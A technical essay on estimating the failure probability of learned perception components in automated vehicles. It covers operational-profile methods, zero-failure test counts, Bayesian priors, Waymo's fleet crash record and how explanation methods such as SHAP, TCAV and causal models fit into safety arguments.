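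Two other features of the method could lower the estimate. The first is how it measures the distance between the classes. Siemens promises only that the classes don't overlap, and a red point just inside the assessor's region can be arbitrarily close to a green point just outside it. The smallest distance in the sample may therefore depend more on the amount of data than on the classes. It was 0.004013 in the Siemens example and 0.002001 in the dense data set. A boundary running straight across the square would pass through at least 250 cells, or 0.4% of the area. Setting λᵢ to 1 in all of them would add up to 0.004 under an even profile, nearly as much as the whole estimate.

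The second is the width of the bell curves, which have a standard deviation of 0.2 in a square with sides of 1. Part of each curve lies outside the square, where there are no cells, so that part of its weight is lost unless the software rescales it. For evenly spread data, the loss would be about 29% of the total weight. It is probably smaller in the Siemens example because the points are concentrated in the middle.

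A team could correct the estimate by choosing empty cells at random, in proportion to the profile, and having people label them, but this is ordinary operational testing. To show that wrong labels add less than 0.001 to λ, the team would need about as many labelled inputs as it would to show directly that the classifier's failure probability is below 0.001. The method can make better use of existing labels, but it still requires new ones.

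### The printed upper bound

For the Siemens example, Dong and colleagues give a variance of 0.000004 and a 97.5% upper bound of 0.004899. These numbers don't fit the paper's formula. The square root of 0.000004 is 0.002, so the bound should be 0.004891 + 1.96 × 0.002, or about 0.0088.

| Data set | Listed variance | Printed bound | Bound using the square root | Bound without the square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
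| Siemens example | 0.000004 | 0.004899 | 0.0088 | 0.004899 |
| Sparse data | 0.000014 | 0.008319 | 0.0156 | 0.008317 |
| Dense data | 0.000002 | 0.005252 | 0.0080 | 0.005253 |

All three printed bounds match the calculation without the square root, apart from rounding. Either the team forgot to take the root, or the column contains standard deviations under the wrong heading. The journal manuscript has the same numbers and formula as the preprint, so comparing the two doesn't show which explanation is correct.

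A rough calculation suggests that the heading is wrong and the listed 0.000004 is a standard deviation rather than a variance. An average error of 0.002982 over 62,500 cells is equivalent to 186 cells that are completely wrong. If each cell had the average weight of 0.000016 and the team tested only one random point per cell, sampling noise would contribute a variance of at most 0.000016² × 186, or about 0.00000005. This is about one-eightieth of the listed value. Uncertainty about the profile could make up the difference only if the typical error in a cell's weight were about nine times the weight itself, which is much harder to explain than a standard deviation of 0.000004.

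If so, the printed bound follows correctly from the model, but it is only 0.000008 above the mean. That margin is implausibly small, and the assumption of independence is one reason. Each bell curve extends over thousands of cells, so a few unrepresentative data points shift the weights of many neighbouring cells together. If the errors in the weights of those 186 cells all moved together, they would contribute about 14 times more to the standard deviation than if they were independent.

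The two bounds differ little in practice here, since both are above the 1 in 1,000 that Siemens mentions and well below the test error of 0.0180. A bound based on this variance accounts for chance variation in the estimates, but not for wrong labels in empty cells.

### From two numbers to an image

The method can't test every cell when the inputs are images. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has images of 28 × 28 pixels. Splitting each pixel's brightness into just two ranges would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, a number with 237 digits.

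Dong and colleagues instead estimate the profile in a compressed space, test only a random selection of cells, and use a sampling method designed for rare failures.

The compression uses a variational auto-encoder, a network that learns to reduce an image to a few numbers and rebuild an approximate image from them. The team used 8 numbers for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They estimated the density of the compressed data set and rebuilt an image from each compressed point. Each rebuilt image is the centre of a cell, which contains all images within a distance of 0.3 for MNIST or 0.1 for CIFAR-10, where distance is the largest difference in any pixel. The closest images of different classes are 0.369 apart in MNIST and 0.106 apart in CIFAR-10.

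The team then draws k of these cells at random and weights each result by the estimated density wᵢ:

E[λ] = Σ wᵢ · E[λᵢ] / Σ wᵢ

V[λ] = ( Σ wᵢ · E[λᵢ]² / Σ wᵢ − E[λ]² ) / (k − 1)

Misclassified images may be extremely rare within a cell. If they make up one in a million images, simple random sampling needs about 100 million images to estimate their share to within roughly 10%. Adaptive multilevel splitting works towards the failures in stages. It starts with random images from the cell and scores how close each is to being misclassified. It keeps, say, the closest tenth, replaces the rest with copies of these, and moves the copies randomly while keeping them at least as close to failure. After six stages, it reaches events with a probability of about 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

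TACPSLab's example command for MNIST uses 10,000 samples and 250 random moves per sample. If every sample makes all its moves at each stage, six stages take about 15 million evaluations of the network, modestly fewer than simple sampling would need. For failures with a probability of one in a trillion, the number of evaluations doubles, while simple sampling would need a million times as many images as before.

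The weighting is harder to defend because it appears to count the operational profile twice. The second assumption requires the data set to follow this profile, so common kinds of image already appear in it more often. Choosing cells at random from the data set therefore reproduces the profile without multiplying by the density.

Suppose that 90 of 100 images are easy ones that the network always gets right, and that it gets 20% of the other 10 wrong. The true failure probability is 0.02. If the easy images are also nine times as dense in the compressed space, the weighted formula gives (10 × 1 × 0.2) / (90 × 9 + 10 × 1), or about 0.0024, which is roughly one-eighth of the true value. The weights would be appropriate if the cells came from an even selection of possible images or, with some adjustment, from a data set balanced by class.

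Uneven weights also make the formula underestimate the variance. If 10 out of 1,000 cells have 99% of the weight, the estimate depends almost entirely on ten results, but the formula still divides by 999. Dong and colleagues saw signs of uneven weights on MNIST, where the variance oscillated as they added cells and the upper bound stayed relatively loose. The estimated failure probability was also much lower than the unweighted average. On CIFAR-10, where the density was more even, the estimate was close to the unweighted average.

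The published estimates for these data sets depend heavily on the procedure. The workshop paper, *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, tested the cells with the highest estimated density and reported 0.0365 for MNIST and 0.2344 for CIFAR-10. The preprint of the full version, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components* (2021), tested a random selection of cells instead and reported 0.000474 and 0.3152. The MNIST estimate thus fell by a factor of 77 between two versions of the method only months apart. Both networks in the full paper had a test error of just over 2% on MNIST, more than forty times the later estimate. The later CIFAR-10 estimate is well above the test error on that data set.

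Much of the CIFAR-10 result is probably explained by a different assumption, that inputs are distributed evenly within each cell. For images, this means adding independent random noise to every pixel, and a camera rarely produces such images. Real changes such as rain, blur or low sun alter many neighbouring pixels together and can easily exceed the limit of 0.1 per pixel. The rebuilt image at the centre of each cell may also be blurrier than any of the classifier's training images. The estimate may therefore be accurate for these artificial images but unreliable for real camera images.

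### Using proofs instead of samples

Formal verification can sometimes prove that a network gives the same answer for every input in a region. In *dependable classification*, Deutschmann and Timpl took this approach for their entry to the Siemens competition, training a neural network and deriving guarantees of local robustness by replacing its nonlinear parts with linear bounds. Such a proof covers inputs that random sampling could miss, but it doesn't show that the answer is right, which still requires a trustworthy label.

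Dong and colleagues suggest that such proofs could also provide values for λᵢ. A provably robust region is usually smaller than a cell, so λᵢ has to be a cautious estimate that allows for failures in the rest of the cell. They propose setting λᵢ to the share of the cell that the robust region covers, but this must be a slip, because the cautious value is one minus that share. If a proof covers 90% of a cell and the label is right, the failure probability is at most 10%, assuming that inputs are evenly distributed within the cell.

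Even the corrected rule is of little use for images unless the proof covers all or nearly all of the cell. In the unit square, a robust region whose sides are 99% as long as the cell's covers 98% of the cell. In the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image, a region with the same proportions covers 0.99⁷⁸⁴ of the cell, or about 0.04%, so the bound on λᵢ would be 0.9996.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components* includes a trial of AI2, a verification tool that calculates bounds on the network's outputs for a whole region at once. AI2 certified none of the cells the team tried. Its bounds can be too loose to certify a cell that has no errors, so this result doesn't show that every cell contained one. If the team had entered the worst-case value of 1 for every uncertified cell, the estimate of λ would have been 1. Sampling gives a more informative estimate but no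 guarantee.

### When robustness and accuracy disagree

Adversarial training trains a network on images altered to mislead it, so that small changes to an image are less likely to cause errors. Dong and colleagues compared it with ordinary training on the CIFAR-10 and MNIST image collections. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the test error from 0.0854 to 0.1628 but lowered the estimated failure probability. On MNIST, the test error hardly changed, going from 0.0235 to 0.0212.

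*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components* reports a similar loss of performance on a physical ground robot, whose detection score on test data fell from 0.988 to 0.801 after adversarial training. An engineer who looked only at robustness might have installed the worse detector.

The CIFAR-10 test error and the estimate can't both describe the failure probability under the same operational profile, because the test error concerns unaltered photographs and the estimate concerns rebuilt images with random noise. Which network is safer depends on how often the vehicle will meet images like the noisy ones. Suppose the original network errs on 30% of noisy images and the retrained one on 20%. Given their test errors on ordinary images, the retrained network would be more reliable overall only if at least 44% of all inputs were noisy. Few cameras produce noisy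 images that often, although an attacker who alters images could make the retrained network the better choice.

It is therefore better to test noisy and ordinary images separately and weight each result by how often such images occur. This keeps the basic formula, λ = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ, but defines the cells by conditions an engineer can recognise, such as darkness or spray on the lens. These cells are too large to have a single true class, so each needs its own labelled test images.

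### Where the operational profile comes from

Developers often balance their training data so that the network learns every class well. A density estimate from such data reflects the developers' selection rather than the conditions of use. Suppose a classifier gets 2% of amber traffic lights wrong and 0.1% of red and green ones. A data set with equal numbers of each colour gives a failure probability of 0.0073. If only 3% of the lights the car meets are amber, the true figure is 0.0016. Dong and colleagues acknowledge the problem and note that their model can relax the assumption that the data match the conditions of use.

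For the underwater vehicle, they applied the method to images from many simulated missions. In the simulator, the team chooses which objects the vehicle meets and how often, so the images can follow the chosen profile exactly. But the estimate holds for the simulated missions, and using it for a real inspection site requires evidence that the site has similar water, lighting and objects.

The method also focuses on classification, while the vehicle uses an object detector. A detector can miss a pipe or put it in the wrong place. The formula could include these failures if the team counted them as errors in each cell, but it would still give a probability per image rather than per encounter.

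Even a correct profile can become outdated. *Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components* gives frost and dimmer light as examples of changes after deployment that can affect performance and lead to accidents. If a team already knows how frost affects the detector, it only needs to update the weight of frost in the profile and recalculate λ, without testing the network again. If the original data didn't include frost, the team first has to find out how often the detector fails in it.

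Dong and colleagues also build a safety-argument template around the four steps, and they intend the estimate to serve as prior knowledge in a Bayesian assessment of the whole vehicle. Because the labels in empty cells are unverified, a prior based on the estimate should be much wider than the published bounds, so that a modest number of observed failures can outweigh it.

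## What test counts and field records can establish

Testers who distrust the labels in empty cells can instead run the component or the whole vehicle under representative conditions and count how many trials it passes and fails. This method requires no model of the inputs.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a component fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below *p* once this chance is at most 0.05:

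(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − p) is about −p. For the inspection vehicle's limit of one missed asset in 2,000, the rule requires about 6,000 representative assets without a miss.

According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), the 95% confidence level means that a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. It isn't the probability that the system meets the limit, which also depends on what the assessors knew beforehand.

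For vehicles, distance replaces the number of trials. To show with 95% confidence that a vehicle has no more than one collision per 3.85 million km, a test needs about 3 × 3.85 million, or 11.6 million, km without a collision. If one collision happens, the distance needed rises to about 18 million km. A vehicle exactly at the limit has a probability of (1 + m)e^(−m) of having at most one collision, where *m* is the distance divided by 3.85 million km, and this probability falls to 0.05 at m = 4.74.

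| Collisions during the test | Required *m* | Required distance (million km) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 11.6 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 18.3 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 24.2 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 29.9 |
| 10 | 16.96 | 65.3 |

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises earlier estimates for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for so few collisions. After one collision, a normal approximation would require only 10.2 million km, which is less than the correct distance for no collisions.

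Testers must also choose the stopping rule in advance. Suppose a team plans to stop at 11.6 million km if there have been no collisions, and otherwise to continue to 18.3 million km and accept one collision. A vehicle exactly at the limit then has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. Even a vehicle twice as safe as the limit has only a 22% chance of completing 11.6 million km without a collision.

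Deaths are much rarer than collisions. The research organisation RAND used US figures for 2013, when 32,719 people died in nearly 3 trillion miles of driving. At that rate, the rule requires about 275 million miles without a death. In a mailing-list exchange about this argument (*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*), Jones (2025) objected that its assumptions were simplistic. Strigini (2025) defended the conclusion for cases where accident-free driving is the only evidence, and noted that the inference assumes that the system and its pattern of use do not change. Assessors usually have other evidence, so they need to establish how much driving it can replace.

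### Shortening the test with prior knowledge

In Bayesian statistics, the assessor describes what is known before the test as a probability distribution, called the prior, and then updates it with the test results. For pass/fail trials, the usual prior is a beta distribution, whose two parameters behave like counts of failures and successes. A Beta(1, 1) prior treats all failure probabilities from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* trials without a failure, the probability that the component meets the limit *p* is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹, so this prior shortens the test by one trial.

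Reducing the number of test assets further requires a more informative prior. Beta(1, 3001) is equivalent to 3,000 earlier trials without a failure, so it halves the 6,000 assets in the example. If those earlier trials were simulated missions, the reduction assumes that each simulated asset is as informative as a real one, and the formula provides no way to check this.

Few assessors can honestly specify a whole prior distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao, Bev Littlewood, Peter Bishop and others developed, requires only a partial statement of belief, such as 90% confidence that the collision rate is at most a tenth of the limit. It then uses the least favourable prior consistent with that statement. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies a variant to road tests to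 use prior knowledge without optimistic bias.

If the test produces no collisions, the least favourable prior in this example has only two values. It puts the 90% at exactly a tenth of the limit, the worst rate that the statement allows. It puts the other 10% just above the limit, where an unsafe vehicle is most likely to get through the test. With prior confidence θ instead of 90%, the probability that the vehicle meets the limit is

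θe^(−0.1m) / (θe^(−0.1m) + (1 − θ)e^(−m))

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most a tenth of the limit | Collision-free distance for a 95% probability of meeting the limit (million km) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12.6 |
| 70% | 9.0 |
| 80% | 6.7 |
| 90% | 3.2 |
| 95% | 0 |

At 95% the test is unnecessary because the prior already contains the conclusion. The method therefore depends on how well the assessor can justify θ, for example from the design process or component tests. After a collision, the assessor must also state how good the vehicle could plausibly be. If the vehicle might be perfect, the least favourable prior puts all the favourable belief on a rate of zero, which a single collision refutes.

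### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme value methods use encounters that almost ended in a collision. Testers record the smallest margin in each encounter, such as the time to collision, fit a curve to the tightest cases and extend it to zero. The standard curve is the generalised Pareto distribution, which has a scale σ and a shape ξ. Once an encounter has come within a margin *u*, the chance that it uses up the whole margin is

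(1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

As an invented example, suppose a vehicle comes within one second of a collision 100 times per million km, and σ is 0.1 seconds.

| Shape ξ | Chance that a near miss becomes a collision | Average distance per collision |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 | No collisions |
| 0 | 0.000045 | 220 million km |
| 0.1 | 0.00098 | 10 million km |
| 0.2 | 0.0041 | 2.4 million km |

A hundred near misses determine ξ only to within about ±0.2, so a million km of driving couldn't distinguish between most of these rows. More near misses would help only if collisions are the extreme end of the same process, which is doubtful for missed detections. Late braking produces many near misses, but a car that never detects a person may not brake at all, like the Honda and the Mazda approaching the mannequin in reflective strips. Koopman, Hierons and colleagues, in a paper on certifying automated vehicles,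 list extreme value theory among promising new research areas.

### Testing redundant sensors separately

BMW's Personal Pilot L3 drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h and lets the driver look away from the road. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe how BMW assessed the system in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*. They argue that redundancy can greatly reduce the test data needed, and illustrate this with a simplified example.

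A car brakes if at least two of its three sensors (camera, lidar and radar) detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, the expected failure probability is (failures + 1) / (trials + 2), which gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. (A later example in the paper prints the same fractions ten times too small.) If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is

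p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

Testing the whole system as a black box would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, or 100 times as much data. If none of the sensors had missed anyone, it would take about 330 times as much. These are expected values, not 95% bounds.

The reduction in testing depends entirely on the sensors failing independently. Suppose that in one encounter in a thousand, something such as heavy spray blinds two sensors at once. The failure probability is then at least 0.001, about 90 times the estimate, yet there is a 37% chance that 1,000 encounters would include no such case. By the zero-failure rule, 1,000 encounters without a joint miss support only a joint failure probability below 0.003. Showing that it is below 0.000011 would take about 270,000 such encounters, so the reduction disappears if a team has to test for independence.

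Werling and colleagues therefore support independence through design, using different types of sensor and separate training data sets. Where engineers can identify a common cause, they can split the data by it and estimate each failure probability separately. Rain, for example, shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the braking distance. But Werling and colleagues acknowledge that dependence is difficult to estimate from rare failures. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving* also considers correlated subsystems and concludes that redundancy doesn't necessarily solve the testing problem.

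### CUBICS: a separate record for each situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night, and keep a record of successes and failures for each. They express each record as an opinion in subjective logic, a calculus that separates evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. An opinion consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. After *r* successes and *s* failures, they are

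- belief = r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The 2 is the conventional weight of the prior. To turn an opinion into a single probability, the method adds a fraction of the uncertainty to the belief. This fraction, called the base rate, is normally one half, which gives (r + 1) / (r + s + 2). Werling and colleagues use the same kind of Bayesian estimate. An opinion of this kind is a beta distribution in another notation.

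When it is uncertain which situation a vehicle is in, CUBICS divides the observation between the possible situations. For example, a miss when the probability of rain is 80% adds 0.8 failures to the record for rain and 0.2 to the record for dry weather. The method weights the situations by how often they occur to obtain an overall opinion.

Herd and colleagues first simulated eight combinations of rain, wind and time of day. Over 5,000 cycles, the estimates converged on the true rates. This mainly shows that the arithmetic is correct, because the simulation followed the method's assumptions and always supplied the true situation.

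They then tested YOLOv12, an object detector, on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 annotated driving images. They measured recall, the share of annotated people that the detector found.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.347 | 0.0001 | 0.653 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.350 | 0.0005 | 0.650 |
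| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.578 | 0.416 | 0.005 | 0.581 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.208 | 0.708 | 0.083 | 0.250 |

The result for fog is poor even for such a small sample, with a 95% interval of about 0.10 to 0.44. If the 22 outcomes were independent, a detector with a recall of 0.653 would do this badly less than once in 10,000 tests. However, several of these people may appear in the same image, which would weaken the evidence. Herd and colleagues classify this as a case where recall appears adequate but uncertainty is high, but a recall of 0.25 looks more like a weakness that also needs further testing.

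Combining the situations leaves the estimated recall at 0.653 but raises the uncertainty from 0.000081 to 0.00174, a factor of about 21. For bicycles, cars and trucks, the factor is between 15 and 25. The combined estimate is as uncertain as one based on about 1,150 observations instead of 24,650, so its 95% interval is 4.6 times as wide, about ±0.028 instead of ±0.006.

Some of this increase is an artefact of splitting the data. Each situation has its own prior weight of 2, so dividing the same data among 20 well-filled situations multiplies their average uncertainty by about 20, even if the detector performs equally well in all of them. For roads with the same mix of conditions as the images, the pooled figure probably understates the uncertainty by less than the factor suggests. It becomes misleading when the mix changes. People in fog at dawn or dusk make up only 0.09% of the people in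 the test. If they made up 10%, the expected recall would fall to about 0.61.

Small samples also make the method sensitive to its inputs. Changing the base rate from 0.1 to 0.9 hardly affects the estimate for clear days but moves the one for fog from 0.217 to 0.283. Errors in identifying the weather can matter much more. Under Herd and colleagues' formulas, if 1% of the clear daytime observations went into the fog record by mistake, the estimated recall for fog would double to about 0.51 and its uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030. This suggests that such errors can produce overconfidence, although Herd and colleagues conclude that they mainly blur the differences between situations.

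Engineers can use the approach to decide where to test next, but it doesn't reduce the amount of evidence they need. Showing a failure probability below 1 in 2,000 in each of 20 situations would take about 120,000 trials without a failure. Herd and colleagues also note that the method can't account for conditions nobody has listed, and that it treats all misses alike, whether the person is nearby or distant and mostly hidden. The recall of 0.653 is therefore not the detector's success rate for people in the car's path.

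### The record of a driverless fleet

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is enough driving to give usable counts of even fairly rare crashes.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
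| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The reduction in serious crashes for Waymo's cars is based on about three such crashes, compared with the 58 the benchmark predicts. The cars were also in 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with a predicted 93.

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers of passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same areas. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most and adjusts the injury benchmark for crashes that people don't report to the police, but it doesn't adjust for time of day. The figures exclude freeways and combine all software releases. Waymo acknowledges that its cars haven't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

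The operator published these figures itself, so an outside comparison is valuable. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than human drivers'. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates for 2021 to 2024 as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. According to Collision Repair Mag, the Austin figure comes from about 555,000 miles. At the average rate, human drivers would have had about two crashes over that distance, so the Austin result is very weak evidence.

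Another objection is that driverless cars are often empty, so fewer people can get hurt in them. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined federal crash reports from all operators and found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the more severe crashes, 28% of the driverless ones and 66% of the human-driven ones caused an injury. For occupied driverless cars the share was 44%, so occupancy explains about 42% of the gap. Occupancy can't explain all of Waymo's advantage, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injury crashes.

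Together, these findings are strong evidence that Waymo's service causes fewer injuries than human drivers would on the same streets. They are much weaker evidence about any one learned component, because the cars have several types of sensor and remote staff can help in unusual situations. A camera detector might miss one pedestrian in a hundred without causing a crash if the lidar detected the pedestrians it missed. A manufacturer that used the same detector in a car with only cameras couldn't rely on Waymo's record.

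Crash reports are also a poor guide to causes. Jang used a language model to analyze the operators' descriptions of crashes. In 26 cases, data on the damaged areas indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model's output matched in only 7. If the descriptions leave it unclear which car hit the other, they are unlikely to show whether the detector or the planner failed.

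A good average can also hide a danger to a small group. The University of York's *How safe is safe enough?* (2020) gives the example of a system that is more likely to hit highway construction workers. Such collisions would hardly change the overall crash rate, but courts and the public would be unlikely to tolerate them.

### After an update or a move to a new city

A software update can invalidate earlier evidence even if it improves average performance. Suppose a vehicle's record supports a 95% probability that it meets its limit. Engineers then put the chance at 10% that an update has changed the vehicle's behaviour so much that the old record no longer counts, in which case they would give it a 50% probability of meeting the limit. The overall probability falls to 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 90.5%, so the probability that the vehicle misses its limit rises from 5% to 9.5% without any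 new failures.

The strictest response is to repeat road tests after every change to the system, which the University of York post notes developers would have to do. Zhao and colleagues instead looked for a trend across updates by fitting software reliability growth models to 51 months of data on how often human drivers took over from Waymo's test cars. Such a trend can show steady improvement, but applying it to the next release assumes that the trend will continue. The data also record takeovers rather than collisions. Berk (2018) leaves the mathematical modelling of updates to future research.

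Large fleets can collect new evidence quickly. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts Waymo's total at 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, so the fleet has since driven nearly 4 million miles a week. By the zero-failure rule, a new release must drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it causes fewer of them than human drivers, which would take the fleet less than four weeks. For deaths, RAND's figure is 275 million miles, which would take about 16 months, and the release would probably be obsolete by then. In both cases, the public is exposed to the risk before the evidence is available.

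Moving the same software to a new city changes its operational profile. As in the frost example, engineers can reweight results only for conditions they have already tested, and Waymo's current cities get little snow. Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes also varies with local crash rates, from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so the same injury-crash rate can look much better in San Francisco than in Phoenix.

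Component tests are easier to repeat than road tests, because engineers can run a new detector on old recordings within hours. But reusing a test set can make its results less reliable. Werling and colleagues recommend keeping validation data separate and restricting developers' access to it. If a team tests 20 detectors on the same 6,000 assets, and each detector has a probability of exactly 1 in 2,000 of missing any given asset, each has a 5% chance of missing none. If their results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes, and the team might then install it as the one that met the limit.

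## Which safety claims an explanation can support

Passing a test doesn't show whether a pedestrian detector is reliable or was lucky. Even if luck played no part, the result doesn't show what the detector responded to. It may recognise people by their outline or by the crossing they are standing on. Explanation methods are meant to identify this, but their outputs range from heatmaps and altered images to causal diagrams and mathematical proofs, and these support different claims.

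### How the main methods work

Feature attribution divides the credit for an output among the parts of the input. SHAP, one of the most popular methods, treats these parts as players in a cooperative game. If there are n parts, and v(S) is the model's output when it sees only the parts in the set S, the share of part i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. This is the average change from adding part i, over every order in which the parts could arrive. Suppose a detector's confidence that it sees a person is 0.1 with the torso and legs hidden, 0.5 with only the torso visible, 0.3 with only the legs visible, and 0.9 with both. The torso adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its share is 0.5. The legs get 0.3, and the two shares add up to the whole rise of 0.8. The shares depend on what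 the analyst puts in place of a hidden part, such as grey or a blurred background.

In *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 experts on explanation methods and certification. They found that practitioners often choose SHAP because it is open-source and easy to use, although the interviewees were sceptical of its reliability.

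The layers of an image network contain feature maps, which are grids that record where in the image a pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the network's "person" score over each map Aₖ to get a weight αₖ, then draws max(0, Σ αₖAₖ) as a heatmap. Bright areas raise the score. Fresz and colleagues point out that a highlighted area doesn't show whether the network used shape or texture there.

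Concept-based methods can be more specific. In one called TCAV, an analyst collects images that contain a concept, such as reflective strips, and random images that don't. A linear classifier learns to separate the two groups using the network's internal activations, which gives a direction in activation space that represents "strips". The analyst then checks, for many images of people, whether a small step in this direction raises the "person" score. If it does so in only 5% of them, strips make a detection less likely in almost all of the images. However, TCAV can only test concepts that somebody has already thought of.

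A counterfactual is an altered input that produces a different output. The method searches for the x′ that minimises the distance ‖x′ − x‖ subject to M(x′) ≠ M(x). If the detector misses a pedestrian wearing strips, the method might return the same image with the strips at the knees darkened, in which the detector does detect the pedestrian.

Surrogate methods replace the model with one that people can read. LIME makes altered copies z of an input and chooses a simple model g that minimises Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², where f is the original model and π(z) gives more weight to copies close to the input. The surrogate g is useful only if it matches f closely and a person can understand it. Researchers usually assume that people can understand regressions and decision trees, but *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) notes that no formal criterion existed for testing this.

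A structural causal model consists of a diagram, with arrows from causes to effects, and an equation for each variable. It distinguishes E[Y | X = x], the average outcome in cases where X happens to equal x, from E[Y | do(X = x)], the average outcome if someone sets X to x. For example, suppose a detector misses 10% of people at night and 2% by day, and rain makes no difference. If 80% of the rainy images and 20% of the dry ones were taken at night, the miss rate is 8.4% in rain and 3.6% in dry weather, even though intervening on rain, written do(rain), would not change it. A causal model that includes the time of day can correct for this, while a ranking of correlated features may wrongly suggest that rain causes the misses.

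Formal explanation methods calculate bounds on the output for a range of inputs, so they can prove that certain outputs won't occur within that range.

| Method | Output | Claim it could support for a pedestrian detector | What the claim still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Scores or a heatmap for one output | In this image, the detector relied on the person and not on the crossing | Evidence that the scores are faithful |
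| Concept-based | Sensitivity to a named concept | Reflective strips don't lower the score for most people | A complete enough list of concepts |
| Counterfactual | An altered input with a different output | Darkening the strips is enough for the detector to find this person | A check that the altered image could occur |
| Surrogate | A simple approximate model | Near this image, detection depends mainly on contrast | A close match between the two models |
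| Causal model | A diagram with effect sizes | Glare causes missed detections, which cause late braking | The right arrows |
| Formal | A proven range of outputs | No change within set limits makes the detector lose this person | Limits that cover real changes |

None of these claims contains a failure probability, so the argument still needs a separate reliability estimate.

### A safety argument for weaning patients from ventilators

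The clearest early case of explanations in a safety argument is *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021), which studied a network that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a mechanical ventilator in the next hour. If doctors remove the breathing tube too early, they may have to put it back urgently, but waiting too long raises the patient's risk of complications such as pneumonia. The safety requirement was that the prediction be "timely", with no numerical target.

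The team compared six types of model on MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital records, using AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation of the two groups. The neural network scored 0.923, and logistic regression, the best of the models a doctor could read directly, scored 0.827. The team chose the network and used explanations to make up for its opacity. In their safety argument, drawn in GSN, explanations serve as evidence for three claims.

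One claim is that the training respected the safety requirement. The team had to decide whether to train on patients who had needed the tube again within 48 hours, since doctors may have removed it too soon. They trained one network with these patients and one without, then picked a test patient on whom the two disagreed. The network trained with them wrongly predicted that this patient was ready to have the tube removed. Influence functions, which estimate how each training example affects the error on a given case, ranked three of these patients among the 15 most harmful examples. The team therefore excluded all such patients from training. One test patient is weak evidence for that decision, and three out of 15 is suspicious only if such patients make up well under a fifth of the training data.

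An explanation can also support the claim that the predictions have a valid clinical basis. Jia and colleagues used DeepLIFT, a feature-attribution method for neural networks, and averaged its scores over the data set. The five most important inputs were the patient's level of sedation, the oxygen concentration, the ventilator mode and two airway pressures. Ethnicity, gender and age scored close to zero. Clinicians supported this ranking, and it was consistent with published weaning checklists. This agreement is reasonable evidence that the network isn't relying on absurd inputs, although a ranking alone doesn't show that it uses each input correctly.

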